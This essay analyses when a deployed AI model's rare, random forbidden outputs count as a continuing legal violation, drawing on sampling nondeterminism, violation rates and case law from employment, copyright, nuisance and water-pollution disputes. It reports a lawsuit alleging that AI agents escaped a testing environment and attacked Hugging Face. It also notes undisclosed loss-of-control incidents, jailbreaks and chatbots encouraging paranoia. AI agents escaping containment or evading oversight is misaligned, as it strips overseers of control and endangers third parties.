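# When a Deployed AI Model's Violation Counts as Continuing

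## What is a violation when a model's outputs vary at random?

A continuing violation is a breach that the law treats as still going on, rather than as finished or as a series of separate breaches. A familiar example is a factory that leaks waste into a river until somebody plugs the leak. An inspector can check on any given day whether it is still leaking. AI models don't fit this example well because their outputs are partly random. A chatbot or image generator may give a forbidden output once in a thousand requests, or once in a million, and its provider (the company that offers it to the public) may greatly reduce that rate without bringing it to zero. This became a practical problem in 2026, when courts had to deal with xAI's claims to have fixed its chatbot Grok, and US vehicle regulators had to deal with a software recall of Waymo's driverless cars over their behaviour around school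 buses.

### How a model arrives at an output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is generated. From the text so far, including the user's request and any hidden instructions from the provider, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

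Rare outputs are possible because the formula gives every token a probability above zero. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is exp(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all tokens j, and the exponential of any number is positive. T is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal (score 10) and one that begins an answer (score 3). The model picks the answer token about once in 1,100 tries at temperature 1 and about once in 1.2 million at temperature 0.5. Some decoders discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which reduces those tokens' probability to zero.

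Image generators work differently but also depend on chance. Many are diffusion models, which *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes as breaking images down into noise and rebuilding them by a random process. The same prompt entered twice gives two different pictures.

A model may also refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random generator). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests were refused in some runs and partially or fully answered in others. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Responses were by far the least stable for requests about copyright and the most stable for requests about self-harm, which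 Larsen attributes to how clearly safety training covers each subject. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Setting the temperature to 0 often fails to remove the variation, even though the decoder then always takes the top-scoring token and should, in theory, give the same reply to the same request. Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of requests flip at temperature 0, though part of that came from inconsistency in the AI model that graded the replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which one large model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

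The replies vary because computers round as they add. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits of the result. A server handles requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, those last digits determine which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a test load that had taken 26.

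Software for running models has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which also cites evidence that outputs change with the number and type of chips and with numerical precision. But the routines are not yet universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still described reproducible text at temperature 0 as an assumption that fails in practice. Where a model uses outside tools, Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed does not stop a web page or database from changing between runs.

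Even if a provider removed all of this variation, users would still send millions of different requests, and some of those would produce a forbidden output every time. Whether a forbidden output appeared would then depend on which requests people happened to send.

### The violation rate

The violation rate, p, is the probability that one request, drawn from a stated set, yields a forbidden output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a single request as the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The violation rate is the average of these probabilities over the set. The paper found that many requests had a small elicitation probability, under 1% but above zero, including some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's refusals) that seemed not to work.

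If n requests come independently from that set, the chance of at least one forbidden output is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in a million, that chance is 0.1% for a test of 1,000 requests and 63% for a million requests. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of requests while deployed models handle billions a day, so testing can miss a failure that occurs routinely in use.

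A figure for p is meaningless unless the set of requests is specified. Suppose a system receives 50 million requests a day, of which 5,000 are deliberate attempts to get a forbidden output, and 500 of those attempts succeed. If no other request produces a forbidden output, p is 1 in 100,000 over all traffic and 1 in 10 over deliberate attempts. A provider will probably quote the first figure and a plaintiff the second, and both will be right. Researchers face the same problem when they compare systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined attack success rates, the share of jailbreak attempts that work, and concluded that many comparisons between systems are between unlike quantities.

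A violation rate also depends on whether it is calculated per user or per message. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. These figures measure users' distress rather than the model's failures, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

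Two very different systems can also have the same average p. In one, every request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a forbidden output. In the other, 1 in 100,000 requests produces a forbidden output every time, and the rest are safe. Anyone who learns the wording of one of those requests can make the second system fail at will, which nobody can do to the first. Real systems lie somewhere between, though Jones and colleagues find that a few high-risk requests often account for much of the risk.

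### Layers of a deployed system, and how providers patch them

The weights of a model are only one part of what a user deals with. The deployed system is everything that shapes an output in use, and a patch is any change to it meant to stop a behaviour. Each layer has its own kind of patch:

- The model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a provider patches them by fine-tuning, which is further training, for instance on examples of refusals.
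- The instructions are text that the provider places ahead of the user's request, and a patch adds or rewrites a rule there.
- Filters are separate programs that check the request on its way in or the output on its way out, and a patch adds a filter or makes one stricter.
- Sampling settings, such as temperature, govern how often unlikely tokens come up, and a patch can make them rarer.
- Connected tools, such as web search or an image editor, feed the model material or act on its output, and a provider can restrict or disconnect them.

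Providers can also ban accounts or limit a feature to paying customers. These restrictions change which requests arrive, but not how the system responds to any particular request. They can lower p over all traffic without changing p over the hardest requests.

Switching a feature off can bring the rate of violations through that feature to zero, but most patches only lower the rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an update that cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, on prompts about suicide, the share of replies that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves 9 failures in every 100 test prompts. Behaviours that a provider has fixed can also come back.

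### One output, a tendency, or the provider's conduct

When a lawyer alleges a violation by such a system, "violation" could mean a single forbidden output, the system's standing tendency to produce such outputs, which exists even when none appears, or the provider's conduct in offering the system without adequate safeguards. The sources of law so far do not agree on which meaning applies.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found a violation both in ChatGPT's outputs and in the model itself. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, and the court largely upheld the claim. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court reasoned that the model contained the lyrics in a form that simple prompts could bring out, so it held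 an unlawful copy whether or not anybody asked for the lyrics. Each delivery of the lyrics to a user was a further reproduction, and OpenAI was liable for it because the operator stays in control when the prompt is simple. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings likely words together and that its replies are not always identical. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

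The reasoning suits copyright better than most other fields. A lyric stored in a model is itself a copy, which copyright law forbids. But a model that can produce a fake nude image of a real person need not contain any such image, so a court would need another reason to call the mere tendency to produce one unlawful.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, provides one. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a provider did not intend its system for that purpose, the ban on supplying it applies only if two conditions are both met. Such material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent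 that outcome reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. The first condition concerns the system's tendency, and the second mostly concerns the provider's conduct. One freak image would not meet either. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The regulation therefore tolerates some value of p above zero, but it gives no figure.

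In American product liability law, the dispute is over whether a single harmful output can be a defect. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, addresses this in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (ALI Adviser, 2026). Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag can meet its specification and still fail to save someone. But developers write AI safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output that gets through is a departure from intent, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". He would return to an older test of whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect zero failures. This test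 works reasonably well for users but is harder to apply to someone whose photograph a stranger uploaded and who never saw a warning.

Litigants describe the disputed conduct in whichever way helps their case. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), defendants often present chatbot replies as expression so that the claim looks like an attack on speech, while plaintiffs increasingly target the deployed system's guardrails, defaults and marketing.

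### From 500 a day to 50

For example, a deployed system might handle 50 million requests a day. If p is 1 in 100,000 over all of that traffic, the system produces 500 forbidden outputs a day, or about one every three minutes. The provider then applies a patch that lowers p to 1 in a million and announces that it has fixed the problem. The system still produces 50 forbidden outputs a day, or about one every half hour, which adds up to 18,250 a year. If they arrive at random, roughly one hour in eight passes without any, but a day without any practically never happens.

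Suppose a patch cuts a model's forbidden outputs to a tenth of their former rate, leaving 50 a day. Whether the violation has stopped depends on what counts as the violation. If it is a single output, each violation ended as soon as the output appeared, and a new one follows within the hour. If it is the system's tendency to produce such outputs, it continues at a tenth of its former strength. If it is the provider's conduct, it may have ended on the day of the patch, provided the safeguards are now adequate, even though forbidden outputs still appear. It may equally have continued without a break if a competent provider could have reached a rate of 1 in 100 million with the same effort. The daily count cannot determine whether the violation has stopped without a legal test for when a breach continues.

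The answer affects how long a regulator can penalise a provider. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, the AI Office, which enforces the Act directly against certain providers, has five years to penalise an infringement. For "continuing or repeated infringements", the five years start only when the infringement ceases. If the patch ended the violation on 1 March 2027, the AI Office has until March 2032. If the remaining 50 outputs a day continue the violation or count as repetitions of it, the five years have not begun.

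Penalties can depend on the date too. The AI Office may charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to carry out a corrective action, so someone has to decide which day the correction was complete. The Munich court's order against OpenAI instead carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each case of non-compliance, so the maximum total depends on the number of cases.

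The wording of a court order can decide whether the patched system complies. If the order forbids ever producing a certain image, the system would violate it 50 times a day, but if the order requires adequate safeguards, the system might not violate it at all. A judge who believes that the patch ended the violation may see no reason to issue an order.

Rare, random violations also make it hard to sue to prevent future harm. People whom the system harmed before the patch can still claim compensation if they sue in time. But in US federal courts, a person seeking an order against future conduct generally has to show a real and immediate threat that they will be harmed personally. At a rate of 1 in a million, there will almost certainly be victims tomorrow, but hardly anyone can show today that they will be one of them.

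## When does the law treat a violation as continuing?

This question usually arises in court when someone sues late. The time limit for suing normally starts when a violation occurs, so a claimant with old grievances argues that the violation never stopped, and the defendant argues that it ended years ago. Judges and treaty drafters have developed several tests for deciding this, mostly in disputes about employment, copyright, pollution and price-fixing. The tests can give different answers for an AI model that fails at random.

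### Single acts and accumulated ones

Abner Morgan, a Black man hired in 1990 by the US passenger railway Amtrak, filed a racial discrimination complaint with a federal agency in February 1995. The law gave him 300 days to file after the "unlawful employment practice occurred", but many of the incidents were older than that. An appeals court still let him sue over the older incidents because they were sufficiently related to the recent ones.

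In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for what it called discrete acts, such as firing someone or refusing a promotion. Each discrete act is a violation on the day it happens and starts its own 300-day filing period. A recent act does not revive a claim over an older one, however similar, but the claimant can still use the older act as background evidence.

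The Court voted five to four to treat a hostile work environment differently. Racist jokes that may not break the law individually can do so when they continue for years, and that violation has no single date. The whole series is therefore one violation, and a complaint is in time if any act in the series falls within the 300 days. The opinion gives the example of harassment on days 1 to 100, nothing for the next 300 days, and one more act on day 401. An employee who complains on day 401 can recover for all of it, unless the last act is unrelated to the earlier ones or "certain intervening action by the employer" broke the series. The Court did not explain what kind of action would be enough, but an AI provider would presumably argue that its patch qualifies.

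The Court's test depends largely on whether one act would be unlawful by itself. Where the law forbids making a fake nude image of a real person, each image is a violation by itself, so it resembles a firing. A chatbot that feeds a user's paranoia over several months is more like the hostile workplace, since no single message has to be bad enough to sue over. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it encourages paranoia.

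### Adopting a practice and applying it

Sometimes a recent act merely carries out an old decision. In 1995 Chicago gave firefighter applicants a written test. In January 1996 it announced that it would hire from those who had scored 89 or more out of 100, and it did so in several rounds over about six years. A group of Black applicants with lower passing scores objected that the cut-off disproportionately excluded Black candidates. The first of them complained 420 days after the announcement, and the limit was again 300 days, so the appeals court held that the complaint was too late. In its view the later hiring followed automatically from the scores and was not, in words the Congressional Research Service quotes, "the product of a fresh act of discrimination".

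The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010). Jones Day's *Labor & Employment Alert* (2010) summarises the ruling as allowing a complaint filed within 300 days of the employer applying the practice, even if the employer adopted it long before. The ruling rested on one verb in the statute, according to SCOTUSblog's *The Court challenges expectations in review of firefighter testing*. An employer breaks this part of the law when it "uses" a practice with a disparate impact, meaning one that falls more heavily on one group, and Chicago used the scores every time it hired.

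The ruling is narrow because it concerns disparate impact, which requires no intent to discriminate. When a claim requires intent, the claimant must show that intentional discrimination occurred within the time limit. The *Morgan* opinion describes the case of a flight attendant named Evans, whom United Air Lines had forced to resign when she married. The airline later rehired her without credit for her earlier service. She had missed the deadline for challenging the resignation, and in 1977 the Court held that the lost seniority was not a new violation.

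A rule against supplying a system that produces certain images, regardless of the provider's intent, would resemble the rule in *Lewis*. A provider would break it again each day it supplied the system. A rule against knowingly releasing a dangerous system is closer to the one in Evans's case. Under that rule, a claimant would have to find a knowing decision recent enough to challenge, such as a decision to keep the system running after complaints arrived.

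### New wrongs and lingering harm

Copyright law has a particularly clear rule for repeated violations. Paula Petrella owned the copyright in her father's 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta and believed that MGM's film *Raging Bull* infringed it. She renewed the copyright in 1991, told MGM about her claim in 1998 and sued on 6 January 2009. Copyright claims have a three-year limit, so she asked only for relief from 6 January 2006 onwards. The lower courts dismissed the whole case because she had waited so long.

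The Supreme Court reinstated the copyright suit against MGM in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). It relied on the separate-accrual rule, under which every reproduction or distribution of an infringing work is a new wrong with its own three-year clock. MGM could keep its profits from before 2006, but it could still be liable for later sales. In a footnote, the Court distinguished these new wrongs from "harm from past violations that are continuing", which does not start a new clock.

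The First Circuit relied on the footnote in *Foss v. Eastern States Exposition* (2025), a case about online video. Cynthia Foss, a graphic designer, had built a room-sized imitation of a monastery for a brewery's stand at a 2016 fair. The fair's organiser posted videos showing her work on Facebook and YouTube in September 2016 and again in spring 2017. Foss knew about them by early 2017 but did not bring this suit until December 2020. She argued that the videos kept infringing as long as they stayed online. The court answered that this seemed to describe continuing harm from the original decision to post, and held that she had sued too late.

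Foss's better argument was that each day online is a new display of the work and therefore a new infringement. But she raised it only in her reply brief, so the First Circuit refused to consider it. The case leaves open whether keeping material online is one violation or a new one each day.

The difference between Foss's videos and MGM's sales matters for AI. The fair organiser uploaded a file and then did nothing. A provider's servers compute a new output for each request, which is more like pressing another copy of the film. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download is closer to the fair organiser, because it does nothing further when a stranger runs the model and could not stop people who already have copies.

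Some claimants can recover for older violations than Petrella could. Many American courts start the copyright clock only when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this discovery rule applies, rather than the competing rule that the clock starts with the infringing act. The Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages "no matter when the infringement occurred", as Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) reports. If other areas of law take the same approach, it could matter a good deal for AI outputs, because a stranger can generate a fake image in private and the person it depicts may not learn of it for years, if ever.

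### Nuisances that somebody could stop

A nuisance interferes with other people's use of their land or, if it is a public nuisance, with rights that a community shares. American courts distinguish permanent nuisances from continuing ones. A building that juts over the boundary is the usual example of a permanent nuisance. The neighbour has one claim, for all past and future harm, and the time limit for suing starts when the building goes up. Airport noise is usually a continuing nuisance. The California Supreme Court held that it was in *Baker v. Burbank-Glendale-Pasadena Airport Authority* (1985), so neighbours there could sue again as the noise went on, each time for recent harm.

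Whether a nuisance counts as continuing depends partly on whether anyone could abate it, meaning end it or reduce it enough. In *Mangini v. Aerojet-General* (1996), landowners sued a rocket company that had contaminated their property decades earlier. The California Supreme Court required them to show that the contamination could be cleaned up by reasonable means and at reasonable cost. They had no such evidence, so the court treated the nuisance as permanent and the claim as too late.

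This gives an AI provider an odd incentive to claim that its model can't be fixed. If the provider can fix the model cheaply, the failures look like a continuing nuisance, and people can keep suing over recent harm. By insisting that no one can fix them, the provider can argue that the nuisance is permanent and that the time limit for suing began running at launch. But a provider can always switch off a feature on its own servers, so a deployed model is much more like an airport than a wall or poisoned soil.

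Time limits restrain governments less. Under California's Civil Code, no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right. But a government needs something for the court to abate, and California's new case against OpenAI is interesting on this point.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment in July, reached the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026),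 citing the filing, puts the number of agents at about 700. The state seeks penalties for each violation and orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance.

The attack was over long before the state sued, so the California Attorney General alleges a "continuing threat" from OpenAI's testing and development as a whole. The state cites similar attacks that came to light afterwards and OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. Under this theory, the incidents are evidence of a violation that lies in how OpenAI works, and the violation continues even on days when no agent escapes.

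OpenAI says it has since better isolated its testing environments, tightened limits on internet access and added monitoring. A spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the new safeguards work, OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to abate. The state can reply that nobody outside the company can tell whether they work, and its complaint already accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents. The court has not ruled on any of this.

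California's case concerns experimental models in testing, so it will not directly decide when a deployed product is a continuing nuisance. Florida's June 2026 suit might, because it makes a public-nuisance claim about ChatGPT itself, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed the chatbot, including to children, while concealing serious risks. If a court accepted that selling a chatbot in this way is a nuisance, the nuisance would presumably last as long as OpenAI kept doing it.

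### States and cartels

The most systematic definitions come from international law. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles don't bind companies or the national courts that hear cases against them, but they distinguish several ideas that other areas of law treat as one.

Under Article 14, a breach by a finished act happens at the moment of the act, "even if its effects continue". A government that seizes a foreigner's factory has generally committed a finished act, even if the owner is still without the factory ten years later. A breach by a continuing act, such as unlawfully detaining a diplomat, lasts as long as the act goes on and remains unlawful. Under the same article, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long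 as the event does.

How long an AI provider's violation lasts depends on which event the provider must prevent. If the event is the model generating a certain image, it is over in seconds, but if it is the image being available to the public, it may last for years after the model has been fixed.

Article 15 deals with composite acts, such as apartheid, which are series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs once enough acts have accumulated, but it then extends back to the first act and lasts as long as the acts are repeated. This closely resembles the hostile workplace in *Morgan*. Separate breaches of the same rule, however many, do not make a composite act unless the rule itself prohibits the series.

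Article 30 requires the responsible state to stop the act if it is continuing, and to offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". The International Court of Justice considered such assurances in the *LaGrand* case (2001), after the United States had failed to tell two arrested German brothers that they could contact their consulate. The court found it sufficient that the United States had committed to a large training programme for its police and officials, while observing that the programme could not ensure there would never be another failure, and that no state could promise that. An AI provider with a low but nonzero violation rate is in a similar position. Courts need not require it to guarantee that no violation will recur, but *LaGrand* concerned human officials, whose failure rate, unlike a model's, could not be measured over a million test runs.

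In European competition law, a violation can consist of many scattered events. A price-fixing cartel, for example, may hold dozens of meetings over 20 years. In *Commission v Anic Partecipazioni* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the European Commission can treat such conduct as a single infringement if the separate acts form part of an overall plan with a common aim. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing or repeated infringement the five years begin when the infringement ceases. If the Commission proves a single infringement, it can therefore fine the cartel's members for even the oldest meetings.

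EU competition law distinguishes repeated infringements from continuous ones. Trelleborg, a Swedish company, belonged to a cartel of companies selling hoses that carry oil to and from tankers. In 2013 the EU's General Court found too little evidence that Trelleborg had taken part during a period of about two years in the late 1990s, so it held that the infringement was repeated rather than continuous. The Commission could still punish what Trelleborg did before the gap, because the company had rejoined the same cartel, but could not fine it for the gap.

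The time limit in the EU's amended AI Act uses the same wording, so EU judges may well borrow from the cartel cases when they interpret it. The comparison is imperfect because cartel members share a plan, whereas a model's forbidden outputs share a cause but are usually unplanned. A regulator could more easily show that a violation was continuing if it could prove that the provider knew about the outputs and kept the service running for commercial reasons.

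### Training, deployment and output

These doctrines apply differently to each stage of a model's life. Training ends on a particular date, and what follows looks like the continuing effects of a finished act. If a developer broke the law by copying books for training, for instance, the violation ended when the copying did. An exception arises when the trained model is itself unlawful to possess. The Munich court that heard the song lyrics case considered the model to contain copies of the lyrics, and on that view the developer's breach lasts as long as it keeps the model.

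Deployment is best understood as a practice. The provider begins it on the day of release and continues it by running the service, taking payment and choosing each day not to switch the system off. If offering the system is itself unlawful, deployment is a continuing act in the International Law Commission's terms.

Each output is then an application of the practice, like a round of hiring in Chicago. A provider might reply that outputs follow automatically from a decision it made at release, as the appeals court in *Lewis* reasoned about hiring. This argument seems weak because the Supreme Court rejected it for test scores, at least under a statute about "using" a practice, and a score is far more fixed than a model's output. The software makes a new random draw for each output, on the provider's own computers.

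Suppose a company finishes training an image model on 1 January 2027 and offers it to the public from 1 March 2027. The model produces 50 forbidden images a day until the company withdraws it on 1 March 2030. A regulator sues on 1 September 2031, and the time limit is three years. The number of images that the regulator can still act on depends entirely on how the court describes the violation:

| What the court treats as the violation | When the three years start | Images still within reach |
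|---|---|---|
| Training, as a finished act | 1 January 2027 | 0 |
| The decision to deploy, as a finished act | 1 March 2027 | 0 |
| Each image, as a separate wrong (*Petrella*) | The day of each image | 27,300 |
| The whole series, as one violation (*Morgan* on hostile workplaces) | The last image | 54,800 |

The figure of 27,300 covers the 546 days from 1 September 2028 until the withdrawal, and 54,800 covers all 1,096 days of deployment. Under a rule like the EU's, which allows five years from the end of the infringement, the regulator could wait until 2035 and still act against the whole series. An order to stop would be pointless by 2031 because the company has already withdrawn the model. If the regulator had sued in 2029, treating training or the decision to deploy as a finished act would have left no current breach for a court to stop.

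A private victim is worse off than the regulator. Someone whom the model depicted once, on 1 May 2028, has until 1 May 2031 to sue if the limitation period starts when the image is made. In *Morgan*, one employee had experienced the whole series of acts, so it was natural to let him sue for all of them. A person who appears in a single image can hardly claim that images of strangers, made two years later, are part of the same wrong against her.

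### The risk of abolishing time limits

A popular model may run for years and fail every day. If a broad reading lets each new failure reopen all the old ones, the time limit does not begin until the provider shuts the service down. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected to this kind of delay in her partial dissent in *Morgan*. She wrote that an employee could put up with a hostile workplace for ten years and sue in the eleventh, when witnesses have gone and memories have faded. She would have treated each day of hostility as a separate occurrence and let claims over the older days lapse.

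The majority replied that an employer can plead laches, a defence against claimants whose unreasonable delay harms the defendant. That answer is reasonable for private lawsuits but poor for AI cases brought by governments, because courts have traditionally not allowed the defence against the state, as the majority acknowledges in a footnote.

Separate accrual avoids most of the problem, since claims over old violations expire while claims over new ones remain open. Justice Stephen Breyer still objected, dissenting in *Petrella*, that an owner could sue for profits every three years until the copyright ran out. The majority answered that an owner who wins once will probably get an order against further infringement, so there should be little left to sue over. That answer works better for a film, which a studio can stop selling, than for a model that keeps failing at a low rate after an order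 to fix it.

But narrow readings also have a drawback, and it seems worse. If the limitation period ran only from release, a provider that went three years without a lawsuit could keep producing the same forbidden outputs indefinitely. The *Petrella* majority observed that dismissing the whole suit would in effect have given MGM a free licence to the screenplay for the rest of the copyright term. In *Lewis* the Court admitted that either reading could produce odd results. Employers might have to defend years-old practices after the evidence was gone, but under the city's reading an employer that escaped an early challenge could keep using an unlawful test indefinitely.

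Separate accrual therefore looks like the best available rule for outputs that are each unlawful on their own. The cumulative rule makes more sense for harms that have to build up, such as those from months of conversation with a vulnerable user. O'Connor's worry about lost evidence also applies less to AI providers than to employers, at least in principle, because a company can store an old model with its filters and settings and run it again years later, while a foreman's memory can't be preserved that way. If the company has deleted them, or relied on outside tools that have since changed, her objection applies in full.

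## Is a violation that happens now and then still ongoing in between?

A model that produces one forbidden output a week complies with the law almost all the time. American courts have had to decide, mostly in water pollution cases, whether a defendant with that kind of record is still breaking the law between breaches. The most detailed rulings concern a meat-packing plant in Smithfield, Virginia.

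### The plant on the Pagan River

The plant discharged waste water into the Pagan River under a permit that a Virginia state board issued in 1974. The permit limited several pollutants and required the operator to measure them and report the results. Gwaltney of Smithfield, which bought the plant in 1981, often exceeded the limits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc* (1987) lists 87 breaches for nitrogen, 34 for chlorine and 31 for faecal bacteria in less than three years.

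In March 1982, Gwaltney installed new equipment to fix its chlorine problem. It made more changes that summer and had no chlorine breach after October. The nitrogen problem took longer to solve. The company finished modifying its treatment works in October 1983, but it exceeded the nitrogen limit again that winter. Its last breach before the lawsuit was on 15 May 1984. Two environmental groups, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued on 15 June. The trial court ordered Gwaltney to pay $1,285,322, mostly for the chlorine breaches.

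The Clean Water Act lets private citizens sue anyone "alleged to be in violation" of a permit. Gwaltney argued that it was not in violation on the day of the suit because its last violation had occurred a month earlier. *Gwaltney Eight Years Later* (Wiygul, 1995) recounts that federal appeals courts had already split three ways. The Fifth Circuit required a violation at the time of the complaint. The First Circuit required a continuing likelihood that the defendant would violate the Act again unless a court stopped it. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, allowed suits over violations entirely in the past.

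The Supreme Court rejected the Fourth Circuit's view, but it read "to be in violation" as covering intermittent as well as continuous violation. It defined either kind as "a reasonable likelihood that a past polluter will continue to pollute". The citizen-suit section uses the present tense throughout, and it requires citizens to warn a company before suing, which would be pointless if the company could not avoid the suit by complying. The Court cited a remark from the Act's legislative history that a company exceeding its limits one month in three is as much in violation as one that always exceeds them. Plaintiffs could start a suit by alleging such a pattern in good faith, but they had to prove it at trial.

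Justice Antonin Scalia, writing separately, said that a company remains in violation until it has taken measures that "clearly eliminate the cause of the violation". The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Did Justice Scalia support the ‘continuing violation’ theory?* quotes the passage.

### No real likelihood of repetition

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the Fourth Circuit's *Chesapeake Bay Foundation Inc v. Gwaltney of Smithfield Ltd* (1988) set out a test with two alternatives. Plaintiffs can prove an ongoing violation in either of these ways:

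- They can show that violations continued on or after the day they filed the complaint.
- They can offer evidence from which a reasonable judge or jury could find that intermittent violations were likely to recur.

The court added that intermittent violations stay ongoing until there is "no real likelihood of repetition". It suggested that the trial judge consider what the company had done to fix the problem and how likely, judged in advance, the fix was to work. According to Wiygul, every appeals court that had considered the question by 1995 had adopted this test.

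The courts' phrases set different standards, and none of the rulings gives a number. A 5% chance of another breach may not be a "reasonable likelihood", but a judge could still call it a real likelihood. The Fourth Circuit also told the trial judge to consider whether the risk had been "completely eradicated", and a 5% chance fails that test.

By July 1988, when the case was back before the trial judge, both sides agreed that the changes Gwaltney had made before the lawsuit had worked. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still found an ongoing violation in *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield* (1988), because nobody could have been certain that the changes had worked when the suit was filed in June 1984. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding in *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1989), saying that judges should assess the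 likelihood of more violations as of the date of the suit, without hindsight.

The evidence at the December 1984 trial was mostly about how the plant would perform in winter. It had gone seven months without a breach, but those were the warmer months, and experts for both sides testified that cold water was a major cause of the nitrogen breaches. One of the treatment lagoons needed a floating layer of grease to keep it warm, and most of that layer was missing when the experts toured the plant shortly before the trial. The plaintiffs' expert, Bruce Bell, thought that Gwaltney would probably exceed its nitrogen limit in a normally cold winter. Gwaltney's own witness, J. Willis Sneed, said that the company was working to restore the grease, but he admitted to "some doubt every year" about compliance.

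Bell's prediction was wrong. Gwaltney exceeded the nitrogen limit only once more, in September 1985, apparently because of a hurricane. The company argued that its good record made the case moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to decide. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, because liability for a penalty arises on the day of the breach and later compliance does not remove it.

A defendant can still satisfy the test by stopping the activity altogether. Wiygul gives the example of Remington Arms, which ran a shooting range on the shore of Long Island Sound and closed it about four months before a group sued over lead in the water. Remington later removed the shooting equipment, and the Second Circuit found no real likelihood of repetition. An AI provider that switches off image editing has done something similar, but it can usually restore the feature much more easily than Remington could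 have rebuilt its range.

### Spills at the hog farms

The test can cover long gaps between breaches. In the Fourth Circuit's *American Canoe Association, Incorporated v. Murphy Farms, Incorporated* (2005), environmental and canoeing groups had sued two North Carolina hog-farming businesses in January 1998. The farms sprayed hog waste water onto fields, and some of it had run into a creek in November 1996 and July 1997. Three more spills followed the lawsuit, in spring 1999, October 1999 and February 2000. The evidence proved that the first of the three reached the creek, but not that the other two did.

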